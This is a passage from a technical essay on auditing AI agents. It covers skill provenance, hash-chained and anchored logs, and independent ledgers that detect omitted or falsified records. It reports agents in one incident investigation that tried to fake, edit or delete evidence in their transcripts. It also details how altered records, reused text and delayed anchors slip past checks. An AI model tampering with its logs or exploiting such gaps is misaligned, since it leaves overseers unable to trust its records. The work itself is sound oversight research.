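Nian and colleagues cite *SkillCenter* (Sha, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a library of 216,938 skills, as a sign that detailed provenance is feasible. Its pipeline used language models to write 114,565 of the skills from journal papers, preprints, code repositories, web pages and forum posts. When the pipeline revises a skill, each claimed improvement must match an exact quotation of up to 20 words from the source, and a program searches the source text for that quotation. The check shows where a claim came from but not whether it is true. The other 102,373 skills, 47% of the library, came from GitHub and ClawHub and never went through this check.

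Source grounding does not connect a skill to an action. When an agent loads a skill, the software removes the source addresses from the text the agent reads, to prevent outdated or invented links. The skill library keeps the addresses, so an auditor can still find the sources, but only if the harness logged which skill the agent loaded.

Sha and colleagues also found one presentation skill with identical text in 41 repositories. A hash of that text would match every copy, so it would help an auditor find other firms that use the skill but would not show which repository supplied it.

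Their tests also show that the effect of loading a skill varies widely. On tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 could mostly solve alone, its pass rate fell from 87% to 83% with three retrieved skills, and to 84% with three deliberately irrelevant ones. On tasks that depended on conventions described only in a skill, receiving the right skill raised its pass rate from 0% to 72%. A log entry showing that the agent loaded a skill would look the same in all these cases.

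### Removing one field at a time

Suppose the agent in the email case loaded a mail skill and then called the mail tool without specifying an optional setting, and the tool attached the customer's earlier messages. The harness logged each call with its arguments and time. It also wrote an entry for the skill with the publisher's name and signature, the version hash, the permission scope, the mail tool's schema and the time of loading.

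One way to define sufficiency is to consider the possible histories $h$ of a run, the record $R(h)$ that each would leave, and the answer $q(h)$ to each question $q$ in a set $Q$. The record is sufficient for $Q$ if, for all histories $h$ and $h'$,

$$R(h) = R(h') \implies q(h) = q(h') \quad \text{for every } q \in Q$$

A record is sufficient if any two histories that leave the same record always have the same answers. A sufficient record is minimal if removing any field makes it insufficient.

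| Removed field | Undecidable question | Two histories that fit the remaining record |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Did the named publisher release this version? | The publisher released it, or someone else uploaded it under that name |
| Version hash | Which instructions did the agent receive? | Version 1.2 did not mention earlier messages, or version 1.3 told the agent to exclude them |
| Permission scope | Did the agent exceed the skill's scope? | The scope allowed earlier messages, or it excluded them |
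| Publisher | Who answers for the instructions? | Either of two suppliers held the signing key |
| Tool schema | Could the agent have known what the tool would attach? | The schema stated the default, or it omitted it |
| Time of loading | Could the skill have affected the email? | The agent loaded it before drafting, or only after sending |

This record is minimal only if no other evidence survives. If the publisher still offers both versions, the auditor can recover the missing hash by testing the signature against each. A certificate that names the key's holder may make the publisher field redundant, but not if a marketplace signs skills written by others. The fields needed also depend on the questions the audit must answer, since a firm that only wants to know which instructions its agent received could do without the publisher's name.

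### Calls to other skills, remote content and memory

The example is easy to trace because one skill led to one call. Nobody appears to have shown which record is sufficient when skills call other skills, fetch remote content or change the agent's stored memory. Researchers could test a proposed record by pairing runs, as TelemetrySuffBench does. For this test, the two runs in each pair would have the same harm but different responsible parties.

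If a mail skill calls a translation skill that inserts customer details, the auditor needs a record of each skill and of the link between them. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) notes that skills have no formal specification of their dependencies or side effects, unlike conventional software packages. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) proposes a bill of materials for each run, which would list the skills, their versions, the decisions about whether each took part and the relations between them. The complete design combines existing mechanisms, and the paper acknowledges that collecting and matching the evidence adds overhead. Two skills can also leak data together while each stays within its permissions, for example when one reads customer records and the other sends email. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) leaves the security of such combinations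 to future work.

When a skill tells the agent to follow instructions on a web page, the skill's hash and signature remain valid whatever the page contains. To make the agent's actions traceable, the harness would have to save the page itself, not just a hash of it, when the agent reads it.

If an agent keeps memory between sessions, a skill can cause harm long after the agent used it. A skill loaded on Monday could store a note that every email should include earlier messages, and the agent could follow the note on Friday without loading the skill again. Friday's record would contain no trace of the skill. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that the content of a loaded skill stay fixed for the session and that the runtime log the operator's decision on any attempted change, with the hashes before and after. For memory, the runtime would similarly have to log which skill prompted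 each note and which notes the agent read before each action. Even then, if the agent had read hundreds of notes before sending the email, the auditor would know which notes it had read but not which one it followed.

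## Enforcement: making a log that shows tampering

A mediation layer can check and record a tool call before it runs, whichever skill prompted the call. The record may be used as evidence months later, so an auditor needs to know whether anyone has altered it.

### The layer that writes the entries

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe the mediation layer that Nian and colleagues use as their evidence for enforcement. Two lines of code patch the libraries through which an agent calls its model. When the model's reply contains a tool call, the patch pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to a separate service, the gateway, which works in three steps:

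1. It extracts all the text from the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting.
2. It compares the text with 22 patterns for known attacks, such as a destructive command hidden in a database query.
3. It checks the call against the firm's policies.

The gateway then allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for up to five minutes while a person decides. It records the decision in every case.

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues tested. It also flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all database queries with an ordinary "or" condition. Across 1,000 calls on a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

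The test is too small and selective to show how often Aegis would stop attacks in practice. Even if the 48 attacks were a random sample, a result with no misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 6%. But Yuan and colleagues assembled them from documented techniques, and pattern-based rules do best on known techniques. Only two of the attacks try to send data out, and none comes from Aegis's own category for leaks of personal data, the one closest to the complaint about the email.

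Logging a tool call takes much less time than checking it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a six-layer check inside an operating system's kernel. Adding an entry to its protected log took 0.73 microseconds, about a tenth of the time its text filter took.

### A hash chain over three entries

Aegis and Governed MCP both protect their logs with a hash chain. A hash function turns any data into a short value of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same value. Suppose the log has three entries: the agent queries the customer records ($e_1$), the employee refuses to approve the email ($e_2$), and the agent sends it anyway ($e_3$). The recorder computes

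$$h_1 = H(e_1), \qquad h_2 = H(e_2 \,\|\, h_1), \qquad h_3 = H(e_3 \,\|\, h_2)$$

where $\|$ means that the two pieces of data are joined, and stores each hash with its entry. If someone later changes "refused" to "approved" in $e_2$, the entry no longer matches $h_2$. If they replace $h_2$ as well, $h_3$ no longer matches.

This only works if the auditor hashes exactly the same bytes as the recorder. JSON, a common text format for log entries, allows fields in any order, and changing the order changes the hash. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) therefore treats the choice of a fixed format as a security matter.

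A hash chain has three weaknesses. No later hash depends on the last entry, so an intruder could delete $e_3$ or rewrite it with a new $h_3$. An intruder could also change $e_2$ and then recompute $h_2$ and $h_3$. This requires no secret and takes almost no time, and the new chain verifies. Finally, the firm could keep two valid chains, one with the refusal and one with an approval, and show them to different auditors.

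### Signatures, trees and anchors

Digital signatures make recomputing the chain harder. The recorder signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Aegis gives each agent its own signing key. Whoever holds the key can still rewrite the whole chain, but an intruder without it can no longer produce a valid replacement for $e_2$. That intruder can still cut entries off the end, since the remaining entries have valid signatures.

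Checking a single entry in a long chain requires many other hashes. A Merkle tree reduces that number. As transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains, the recorder hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains, called the root. With eight entries and $a_i = H(e_i)$, write $a_{12}$ for the hash of the first pair and $a_{5\text{–}8}$ for the combined hash of the last four entries. Then

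$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a_{12} \,\|\, H(a_3 \,\|\, a_4)) \,\|\, a_{5\text{–}8}\big)$$

An auditor who has $e_3$ and the root needs only three more hashes, $a_4$, $a_{12}$ and $a_{5\text{–}8}$, to confirm that $e_3$ is in the log. For a million entries, the proof needs about twenty. The firm can prove that one email is in the log without revealing any other entry. But a tree on the firm's own server does not prevent a rewrite, because anyone who can change the entries can also compute a new root.

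Anchoring addresses this by depositing the root with an outside party. If the firm later changes an entry or deletes the last entries of an anchored batch, the recomputed root will not match the deposited one. Two auditors who received different versions of the log can each compare their version's root with the deposited one.

| Tampering | Hash chain | Signed chain | Chain with outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
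| Edit an earlier entry only | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Edit the last entry | Missed | Missed if the editor has the key | Detected once anchored |
| Delete the last entries | Missed | Missed | Detected once anchored |
| Recompute the whole chain | Missed | Missed if the editor has the key | Detected for anchored entries |
| Show two auditors different versions | Missed | Missed unless they compare | Detected if both check the anchor |

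Brömme points out that an anchor proves only that a record existed in a particular form by a particular time. If the recorder wrote down an approval that the employee never gave, the anchor would preserve the false approval. An anchor also provides no evidence about calls that never reached the log.

### Protecting what came before a break-in

An anchor protects entries only once the recorder has deposited the root. A method from the 1990s protects them as soon as the recorder has written them. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, wanted entries made before an attacker captures a machine to stay protected afterwards. In simplified form, the recorder attaches to each entry a tag computed with a secret key $K_i$, then derives the next key and erases the old one:

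$$t_i = \mathrm{MAC}_{K_i}(e_i), \qquad K_{i+1} = H(K_i)$$

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag created and checked with the same secret key. An attacker who breaks in after entry 500 finds $K_{501}$ but cannot reverse the hash to recover $K_{500}$, so they cannot forge tags for earlier entries. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee called this property forward integrity. A trusted machine elsewhere keeps $K_1$ and can use it to derive every key and check every tag.

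Forward integrity protects only entries written before the break-in. After that, the attacker has the current key, can derive all later keys, and controls what the software writes. Cryptography cannot make these later entries trustworthy, because a false entry gets a valid tag just as a true one does. If the firm keeps $K_1$, the scheme protects the firm against intruders but does not protect an outside auditor against the firm.

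The intruder may be the agent itself. Brömme cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The investigators documented agents' attempts to fake, edit or delete evidence in their transcripts, and reported limited successful demonstrations of faked tool calls. These findings are a good reason to put the recorder, its keys and its log on a machine that the agent cannot change.

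*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) goes further and treats the logger as untrusted. Auditors regularly challenge the logger to prove that a given entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with the version they saw before. Suppose an auditor kept the root hash of a log with four entries, and the log now has eight. The logger supplies $a_{5\text{–}8}$, the hash covering entries five to eight. The auditor hashes the old root together with $a_{5\text{–}8}$ and checks that the result equals the new root. The two will differ if anyone has changed one of the first four entries.

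Crosby and Wallach's history tree keeps the work for every operation proportional to the logarithm of the log's length. They measured more than 1,750 new events and more than 8,000 audits per second, but they assume that the clients submitting events are honest. In an agent system, the client would usually be the harness, which the firm under audit controls. An auditor could use the method to detect that the firm had changed the log after submission, but not that the harness had submitted a false entry.

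### What Agent Flight Recorder measured

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined most of these parts and measured what each one added. Their recorder writes eight fields for every action:

- the call the model proposed
- the policy check
- any human approval
- what ran
- what changed
- the sources the agent had read
- the versions of the code and skills
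- who delegated the task

The recorder groups entries into batches, called epochs, and builds a Merkle tree over each. It computes $R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1})$, a hash of the tree's root $M_t$ and the previous epoch's result $R_{t-1}$, so that a missing epoch leaves a visible gap. Only $R_t$ and a pointer to the previous value go to a public blockchain.

They compared five configurations, each adding one part to the one before: plain text logging, the eight-field format, a hash chain, Merkle trees over 100 entries, and anchoring. They then tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two.

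| Tampering | Plain log or eight-field format | Hash chain | With Merkle trees | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Create a second version | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the ten positions, not estimates of how often the method would work in practice. The hash chain scored 90% because it missed tampering with the last entry. If tampering were equally likely at every position, it would miss one case in 10,000, but an attacker who wanted to hide the most recent action would choose the last entry.

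The 100% result for Merkle trees also depends on a fairly weak attacker. The edits evidently did not change the later hashes, since an attacker who recomputed the chain would have passed the hash-chain check at every position. An intruder with full control of the machine could recompute the trees too. The test with a second version comes closer to that case, and only anchoring helped there.

Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds with all five parts in place, compared with 20 for plain logging, so the protection added about 28. Once per epoch the recorder also prepared and signed a blockchain transaction, which took around 30 milliseconds but could run in the background. All the workloads were synthetic except a replay of five runs of SWE-agent, a coding agent, with 38 events in total. In that replay, the full system added about 14 microseconds over plain logging.

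Entries stay exposed until the recorder anchors their epoch. The longest exposure is roughly

$$\text{exposure window} = \text{epoch size} \times \text{average time between events}$$

| Epoch size | Window at one event per second | Cost per 100,000 events, cheap chain | Cost per 100,000 events, Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 | $68,850 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 | $6,885 |
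| 1,000 | 17 minutes | $0.23 | $689 |

The cheap chain is a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions separately and settles them on Ethereum. The $2.30 figure is a projection because Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computation each deposit needs on a test network but assumed the fees and the price of the currency.

The assumption of one event per second matters more than the price. An agent that makes 20 tool calls a day would take five days to fill an epoch of 100, but the complaint about the email arrived after one day. A recorder for such an agent should close each epoch after a fixed time, even if the epoch is nearly empty. At one deposit per hour, the cost would still be a few cents a day under the same assumed fees.

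The eight-field format also made the log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure and looked for the relevant policy check, a text search of the plain log returned 79 matches, one of them correct. A search by field returned only the correct one. Because they wrote both the failures and the queries, investigators of real incidents may see a smaller advantage.

### Where to deposit the root

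A public blockchain is one of several places for an anchor. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare five options, including no anchor at all:

| Method | What the auditor must trust | What the parties must agree in advance | Cost per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | Not applicable | None |
| Signed digest | The signing key | Whose keys count | Negligible |
| Transparency log (a public append-only log) | The log's operator | Which log to use | Low |
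| Timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Low |
| Public blockchain | That the chain keeps running | Nothing | Medium |

Bindschaedler and colleagues conclude that only the blockchain lets parties verify a record without first agreeing on an intermediary. They base this comparison on analysis and did not build or measure the other methods. Their conclusion is true of the deposit, but an auditor also has to know which blockchain account belongs to the firm's recorder, which the firm announces separately, for instance in a signed document. The auditor also needs the entry and its proof, which the firm keeps.

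For most audits of a single firm, a blockchain seems unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues themselves say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for an internal audit, and that a transparency log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor. *Mandato* (2026), another mediation layer, anchors its log with qualified timestamps from providers recognised under EU law. It has a plan for measuring verification overhead but no results yet. A blockchain is most useful when two organisations are in a dispute and had not agreed beforehand whom to trust.

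### What a signature adds

Signed logs rank highest on the four-level scale of Nian and colleagues, who place Aegis at this level. But a firm that runs the Aegis gateway and controls its keys could change the employee's refusal to an approval, recompute the hashes and sign the entries again. An auditor would still find a valid log at the highest level. Aegis doesn't defend against this because Yuan and colleagues list the gateway among its trusted parts.

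The scale has no level for anchoring, so an anchored log can rank below a signed one even when it is stronger. *AIAUTHZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate host that keeps a hash-chained log. The log's entries are unsigned, which puts it one level below Aegis. The paper acknowledges that a privileged user could rewrite the whole log undetected unless the operator anchors its latest hash elsewhere. With that anchor, an auditor can detect a rewrite of the anchored entries, which a signature alone would not reveal if the operator holds the key.

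The order of the lower levels is also doubtful. An append-only log prevents deletion, while a hash chain only makes some deletions detectable. A firm could have either without the other, so the chain is not simply a stronger form of the same protection. A more useful disclosure would state who can write to the log, who holds the keys, and where and how often the firm anchors the log. Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading comes closer to this because it rates evidence by how strong an adversary it can withstand.

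If the firm gives an auditor a signed log in May and a different signed version in June, the signatures make it hard for the firm to deny having produced both. Signatures also help when someone other than the firm holds the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that the approval field contain a signature tying the approver to the specific action. If only the approving employee could use the signing key, the firm could not invent the approval. In aiAuthZ, by contrast, each user shares a secret key with the gateway. Kodathala notes that the gateway could therefore forge a user's message, so an outsider who distrusts the operator cannot treat the record as proof.

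Nobody in this work has settled who should hold the keys. The employee's key may be on a laptop the firm manages. A key in secure hardware is harder to steal, but the firm may still be able to make the hardware sign anything. Brömme suggests threshold signatures, where several parties must cooperate to sign, and notes that they depend on how independent those parties are and how they would recover lost keys.

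### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

A tamper-evident log keeps every entry, but data protection law may require a firm to delete some of their contents. If the customer in the email case asked for erasure and the firm deleted the whole entry, the chain would break as it would after tampering.

aiAuthZ handles this by keeping the content separate from what the chain protects. The content of messages and tool calls sits encrypted in its own database columns. Each entry's hash covers a digest of the content and the gateway's decision, but not the encrypted content. To erase data, the gateway clears the encrypted columns, marks the entry as redacted and adds the redaction to the chain. The remaining entries still verify, and an auditor can still see that the gateway allowed the email.

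However, the email's text is gone, and the complaint was about that text. If a firm erased it before the audit, the firm could still show that it had followed the approval procedure, but nobody could check whether the email disclosed too much. Auditors could at least see from the recorded redaction when the firm removed the text.

The digest may also reveal the content. If the content is short or predictable, such as a phone number in a standard sentence, someone could hash the sentence with each possible number until one matched. The firm could prevent this by hashing the content together with a random value and deleting that value along with the content. Copies of the encrypted columns in old backups would also remain readable as long as the gateway keeps its master key.

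Agent Flight Recorder also encrypts the content, but derives the keys from one another. From a master secret it derives a key for each epoch, and from that a key for each event:

$$K_t = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{master},\, t), \qquad k_{t,i} = \mathrm{HKDF}(K_t,\, i)$$

HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys. Deleting an event's key does not make the event permanently unreadable, because anyone with the epoch's key, $K_t$, can derive the event's key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that erasure requires destroying or replacing $K_t$, which also affects the other events in the epoch. By their formula, anyone with the master secret can derive $K_t$ again, so the firm would also have to destroy the master secret or delete the encrypted content. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether such erasure satisfies European data protection law. Nian and colleagues do not establish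 which privacy methods would preserve enough detail for an audit.

The same keys determine how much an auditor can read. The firm can hand over the keys for three events out of a thousand, and the auditor cannot use them to decrypt any others. This works as long as the firm cooperates and the auditor accepts the selection. If a court orders the firm to surrender an epoch's key, the recipient can read every event in that epoch, including those about unrelated customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which could show that an event complied with a rule without revealing its content, but have not built them.

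### Late anchors and absent verifiers

An operator who controls the recorder can also delay the anchor. Suppose the firm normally deposits a root every hour, but holds one back when it learns that the agent has sent something it should not have. The firm can then rewrite the entries, compute a new root and deposit that instead, and every later check will succeed. The only sign of tampering is the late deposit, which could also be due to an outage, since Agent Flight Recorder lets the agent keep working when the blockchain is unavailable.

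The roots and their times are public, so an outsider could notice late deposits without access to the firm's data. Bindschaedler and colleagues mention that someone would have to watch for them but do not say who. The firm would also need to have committed to a deposit schedule and have a rule for missed deposits, such as stopping all external emails until anchoring resumes.

Verifying the entries is harder, because the public sees only the roots. In the design paper for Trillian, its software for verifiable logs, Google expects a few dedicated auditors to run the checks that require the whole dataset. A log of an agent's emails and customer queries is private, so nobody outside the firm could run such checks without its permission. Brömme proposes that a monitoring component regularly check the stored records against their anchors and anchor its own reports. If the firm runs that component,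 the auditor still has to trust the firm to report the results.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest paying for verification by having a recorder's operator deposit collateral that anyone who proved tampering could claim. A claimant would need evidence that the firm had shown someone a record that conflicts with the anchor. Usually only the firm's customers, its auditors or the other side in a dispute would have such a record, so the reward would probably attract few independent verifiers.

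## Enforcement: showing that nothing was left out of the log

An anchored log can pass full verification even if the disputed email is missing from it, because an entry that the harness never wrote cannot be hashed, signed or anchored. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from the goals of Agent Flight Recorder, which protects the events it receives but does not guarantee that all events reach it.

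Financial auditors check that a recorded sale happened by looking for evidence outside the books. To check that the books are complete, they start from an outside record, such as a supplier's confirmation, and look for the matching entry. An auditor of an agent's log often has no outside record to start from.

A system that records every decision will still miss any action that bypasses the decision point. This limits the claim in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which describes its records as complete by construction because the system produces one for every decision. Entries could also go missing without a bypass, for instance if a recorder falls behind in heavy traffic. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) therefore treats completeness under load as a separate question from whether anyone can alter the log.

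### Two histories, one log

Zhao and colleagues prove that protecting a party's own log, however strongly, cannot make up for a missing outside record. In their model, the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) writes its own log and may leave actions out. Independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter those records.

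Let $w$ be one possible history of the period, $R(w)$ the records that an auditor's decision rule uses, and $C(w)$ the truth or falsity of the claim in that history. A rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false. Suppose two histories satisfy

$$R(w) = R(w') \quad \text{and} \quad C(w) \neq C(w')$$

A sound rule must then return "undecidable" for both histories. Their records are identical, so the rule must give them the same verdict, and either of the other verdicts would be wrong for one of them.

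For example, suppose in one history the agent sends emails $a$ and $b$, both with approval. In the other, it also sends $c$ without approval, and the harness omits $c$ from the log. The log lists $a$ and $b$ in both cases, so an auditor who has only the log cannot certify that a person approved every email. Signing the log doesn't help, because the signatures on $a$ and $b$ are valid in both histories. Anchoring doesn't help either, because the fingerprint deposited outside is the same in both.

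The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the agent's own interface records them, the records can be the same whether the employee approved the email or nobody did. Supporting the claim therefore requires an independent record of the approval that includes every argument the policy covers, such as the recipient.

One unapproved email is enough to refute the claim, provided that the log of approvals is complete and independent. Supporting the claim takes much more, because it requires evidence that would have revealed any unapproved email.

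The model also assumes that the audited party never records an action it did not take. The impossibility result still holds without this assumption, since allowing invented entries only adds possible histories. The refutation becomes weaker, because an entry in the agent's log would no longer prove that the agent sent the email. The auditor would also need the gateway's record.

A sound rule can never be wrong, whereas financial auditors accept some risk of error and work with samples, an approach Zhao and colleagues leave aside. An auditor could find omissions by sampling from sources outside the agent's log, but not by sampling the log's own entries, however large the sample. If an auditor asked 300 randomly chosen customers for every email they had received from the agent, and found all of those emails in the log, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of customers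 had received an unlogged email. The list of customers would have to come from somewhere other than the log, and the result would not cover emails to anyone else.

### Three emails in the log, four at the gateway

Zhao and colleagues work through a constructed case about a firm's document agent. The firm's policy is that a grant must cover every email with an attachment that the agent sends outside the firm. A grant is a permission that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email is sent. The firm claims that all such emails in March met the policy. The auditor has the agent's log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

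For one email, the three records agree. The agent's log refers to a grant. At 10:02:11, the server recorded a person's approval of that grant, with the same recipient and attachment. The gateway recorded the delivery four seconds later and computed a matching hash. To support the claim about March, the auditor would need the same match for every delivery, and evidence that all of them went through the gateway.

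Another email refutes the claim. The agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under the employee's account, and the gateway delivered the email to a press address, but the server's log contains no grant for it. If that log is complete for the relevant time, the email broke the policy. This would not establish what the employee meant by confirming.

The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification but lists three external emails with attachments, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its harness does not log, the harness may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no grant for this email, so if the agent sent it, that was a violation. Zhao and colleagues return "undecidable" because the gateway identifies only the shared account. A record of which program connected to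 the gateway could settle whether the agent sent it.

This verdict is correct on the evidence, but it creates a poor incentive, because a firm can make violations harder to prove by letting people and agents share accounts. The firm isn't found compliant either, so the incentive is weaker if customers and regulators treat an undecidable claim as unsupported. Zhao and colleagues leave open who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence to decide a claim.

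### What readers notice in a falsified record

*Hearsay* (Dai et al.) tests the problem on running agents and audits sixteen frameworks. Thirteen have no audit log that qualifies even partially. The other three keep an append-only log, but the framework writes it itself. One of the three adds a checksum, which the framework also computes. The sample includes Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, but not Claude Code, which has no public source code at a fixed version.

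The hash-chain test described earlier used a modified version of the harness aider. In 14 runs, the modified harness left the model's first reply out of the record. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the agent had rerun the tests and that all of them passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice that a record had been altered. They ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks, eight based on production incidents and six from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Each harness ran each task twice, for at most seven minutes, with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent's model. The team then copied 115 of the records and changed each copy once, by omitting, rewriting or inventing an entry. Three models and a panel of people judged whether each record had been altered, seeing one copy at a time.

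| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Omissions flagged | Rewrites flagged | Inventions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 39% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 46% | 80% |
| People (majority of three) | 37% | 10% | 35% | 25% | 46% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate is less useful because Gemini also flagged 42% of the clean records. If one record in 100 were altered, about one in 50 of Gemini's flags would be correct, compared with about one in 12 for Claude. DeepSeek flagged records with an omission only slightly more often than clean ones.

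These rates apply to careful alterations. Dai and colleagues repaired their alteration script until Claude Sonnet 5, shown both copies side by side, picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, not significantly better than chance. Cruder alterations would probably be easier to spot. Because Dai and colleagues tuned the repairs to Claude, the comparison between models is less reliable than the overall finding.

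Readers did no better with the omissions that aider made as it ran. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether each record was a faithful account, Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 incomplete records unfaithful, and 11 of 14 faithful ones. The invented test report was easier to catch because the record contained no test output. Claude flagged it in all 14 cases and DeepSeek in 11.

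The records were still useful for diagnosis. The three models correctly named the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs when given an unaltered record, the failing test's output and the final code changes, and in 3% to 17% when given the final code alone. But they overestimated how well their evidence supported the answer. Claude's output put the share of its cited passages that rested on something other than the agent's own words at 87%, while a mechanical check found 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. A correct diagnosis from a model is therefore weak evidence that the record it used is sound.

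### The replies SWE-agent did not keep

Dai and colleagues also found omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. If a reply contains several calls or an unrecognised argument, SWE-agent rejects it and prompts the model for another. The saved record omits both the rejected reply and the rejection.

With GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, this or a similar gap affected 19 of 28 runs, and 37 of the model's 412 tool calls (9%) were missing from the records. SWE-agent had refused 21 of them because the model sent them in groups and 14 because of an unrecognised argument. The other two remain unexplained. The problem depends heavily on the model. With Claude Sonnet 5, only four of SWE-agent's 28 records had misleading gaps or labels. Across all five harnesses and three models, Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records were misleading, nearly all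 of them from SWE-agent.

SWE-agent did not run the calls it refused, so these gaps hide what the agent tried to do but not anything it did to the outside world. In the email case, an auditor would need the entries that such a harness discards to tell whether the agent kept rewording a blocked email until it got through.

### Comparing the record with a second one

Dai and colleagues found these gaps by keeping a second record, the ledger, outside the harness. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and reply. On the other side, monitoring in the operating system logs each process that starts and each file that changes. Two checks then compare the ledger with the harness's record:

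1. A program splits the harness's record into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output.
2. The omission check looks for each unit from the ledger in the harness's record and reports any that are missing.
3. The reverse check looks for each unit from the harness's record in the ledger and reports any that have no match, because the harness may have invented or rewritten them.

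The reverse check needs exemptions because harnesses legitimately write some text that never reaches the model. For example, when a run ends, the harness may save the last tool output without sending it back. Other exemptions cover outputs that the harness shortened before sending and badly formatted calls that it repaired. The exemptions depend on a unit's position in the record or how it matches the ledger, never on its wording. An early version exempted any text that contained aider's standard error messages, but Dai and colleagues replaced it because an attacker could have exempted invented text by quoting an error message in it.

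| Test | Alterations reported | Clean records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider falsifies its record as it runs | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, on which most of the rules were written | 98 of 115 | not measured |
| New runs with DeepSeek V4 | 109 of 115 | 37 of 115, or 1 with later exemptions |
| New runs with GPT-5.5, rules fixed in advance | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| Two more harnesses with GPT-5.5, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

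The GPT-5.5 runs are the most convincing test, because Dai and colleagues fixed every rule and exemption before the records existed. In the DeepSeek runs, false alarms fell from 37 to one only after they read the records and added exemptions. The GPT-5.5 result of no false alarms in 84 is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%. When Dai and colleagues compared 199 clean records with the ledger of a different task, the reverse check flagged every one, so the checks were not simply too lenient to flag anything.

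The omission check reported missing units in 15 of the 84 unaltered records. All 15 were from SWE-agent and had real gaps. Another four SWE-agent records also lacked a tool call, but the check missed them at the thresholds set in advance. It therefore detected 15 of 19 natural omissions (79%), compared with 29 of 30 planted ones. One of the two additional harnesses had eight omissions, but the original scoring script counted only three because it could not read that harness's database export properly. The result for the two harnesses includes all eight only because Dai and colleagues decoded the export afterwards.

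### Where the checks fail

One of the two alterations missed in the main GPT-5.5 test changed "failed" to "passed" in the last tool output of a run. That output never went back to the model, so the proxy had no copy to compare. The operating system had recorded the exit code, which shows whether the test process succeeded, but the text comparison did not use it.

Reused text is another weakness. Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules, the exemptions and the ledger, and asked it to insert 100 inventions that the checks would miss. The checks caught all 65 that used new wording but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because they require only that a matching unit exists. A stricter rule, which lets each unit in the ledger match only once, caught all 50 attempts in the second round after a one-line repair. However, it also flagged two of 21 clean earlier records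 from the harness cline, while the original rule had flagged none.

A harness could also give the model the same false information that it writes in the record. Dai and colleagues built a harness that replaced a failing test's output with a passing result before either the model or the record received it, so the proxy logged the false result too. The exit code revealed the substitution in all 11 runs where a test had failed, with no false alarms in 14 control runs. An exit code can show whether a test passed, but not whether an email disclosed a customer's name.

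The experiment covered short coding tasks, and one research group operated the whole system. The ledger's necessary contents took 1.08 times as much space as the records it checked, but the prototype used 2.78 times as much because it stored repeated copies. The proxy added about a millisecond to each model call. Agents that run for days and act mainly through remote services would be a harder test, because more of their actions happen out of reach of both the proxy and the local operating system.

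### Where an independent record can come from

Dai and colleagues combined two sources, and a firm could use others. They capture different things, and each has a way around it.

| Source | What it can establish | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Which emails or payments went through, with the arguments that took effect | Any other route, such as webmail in a browser |
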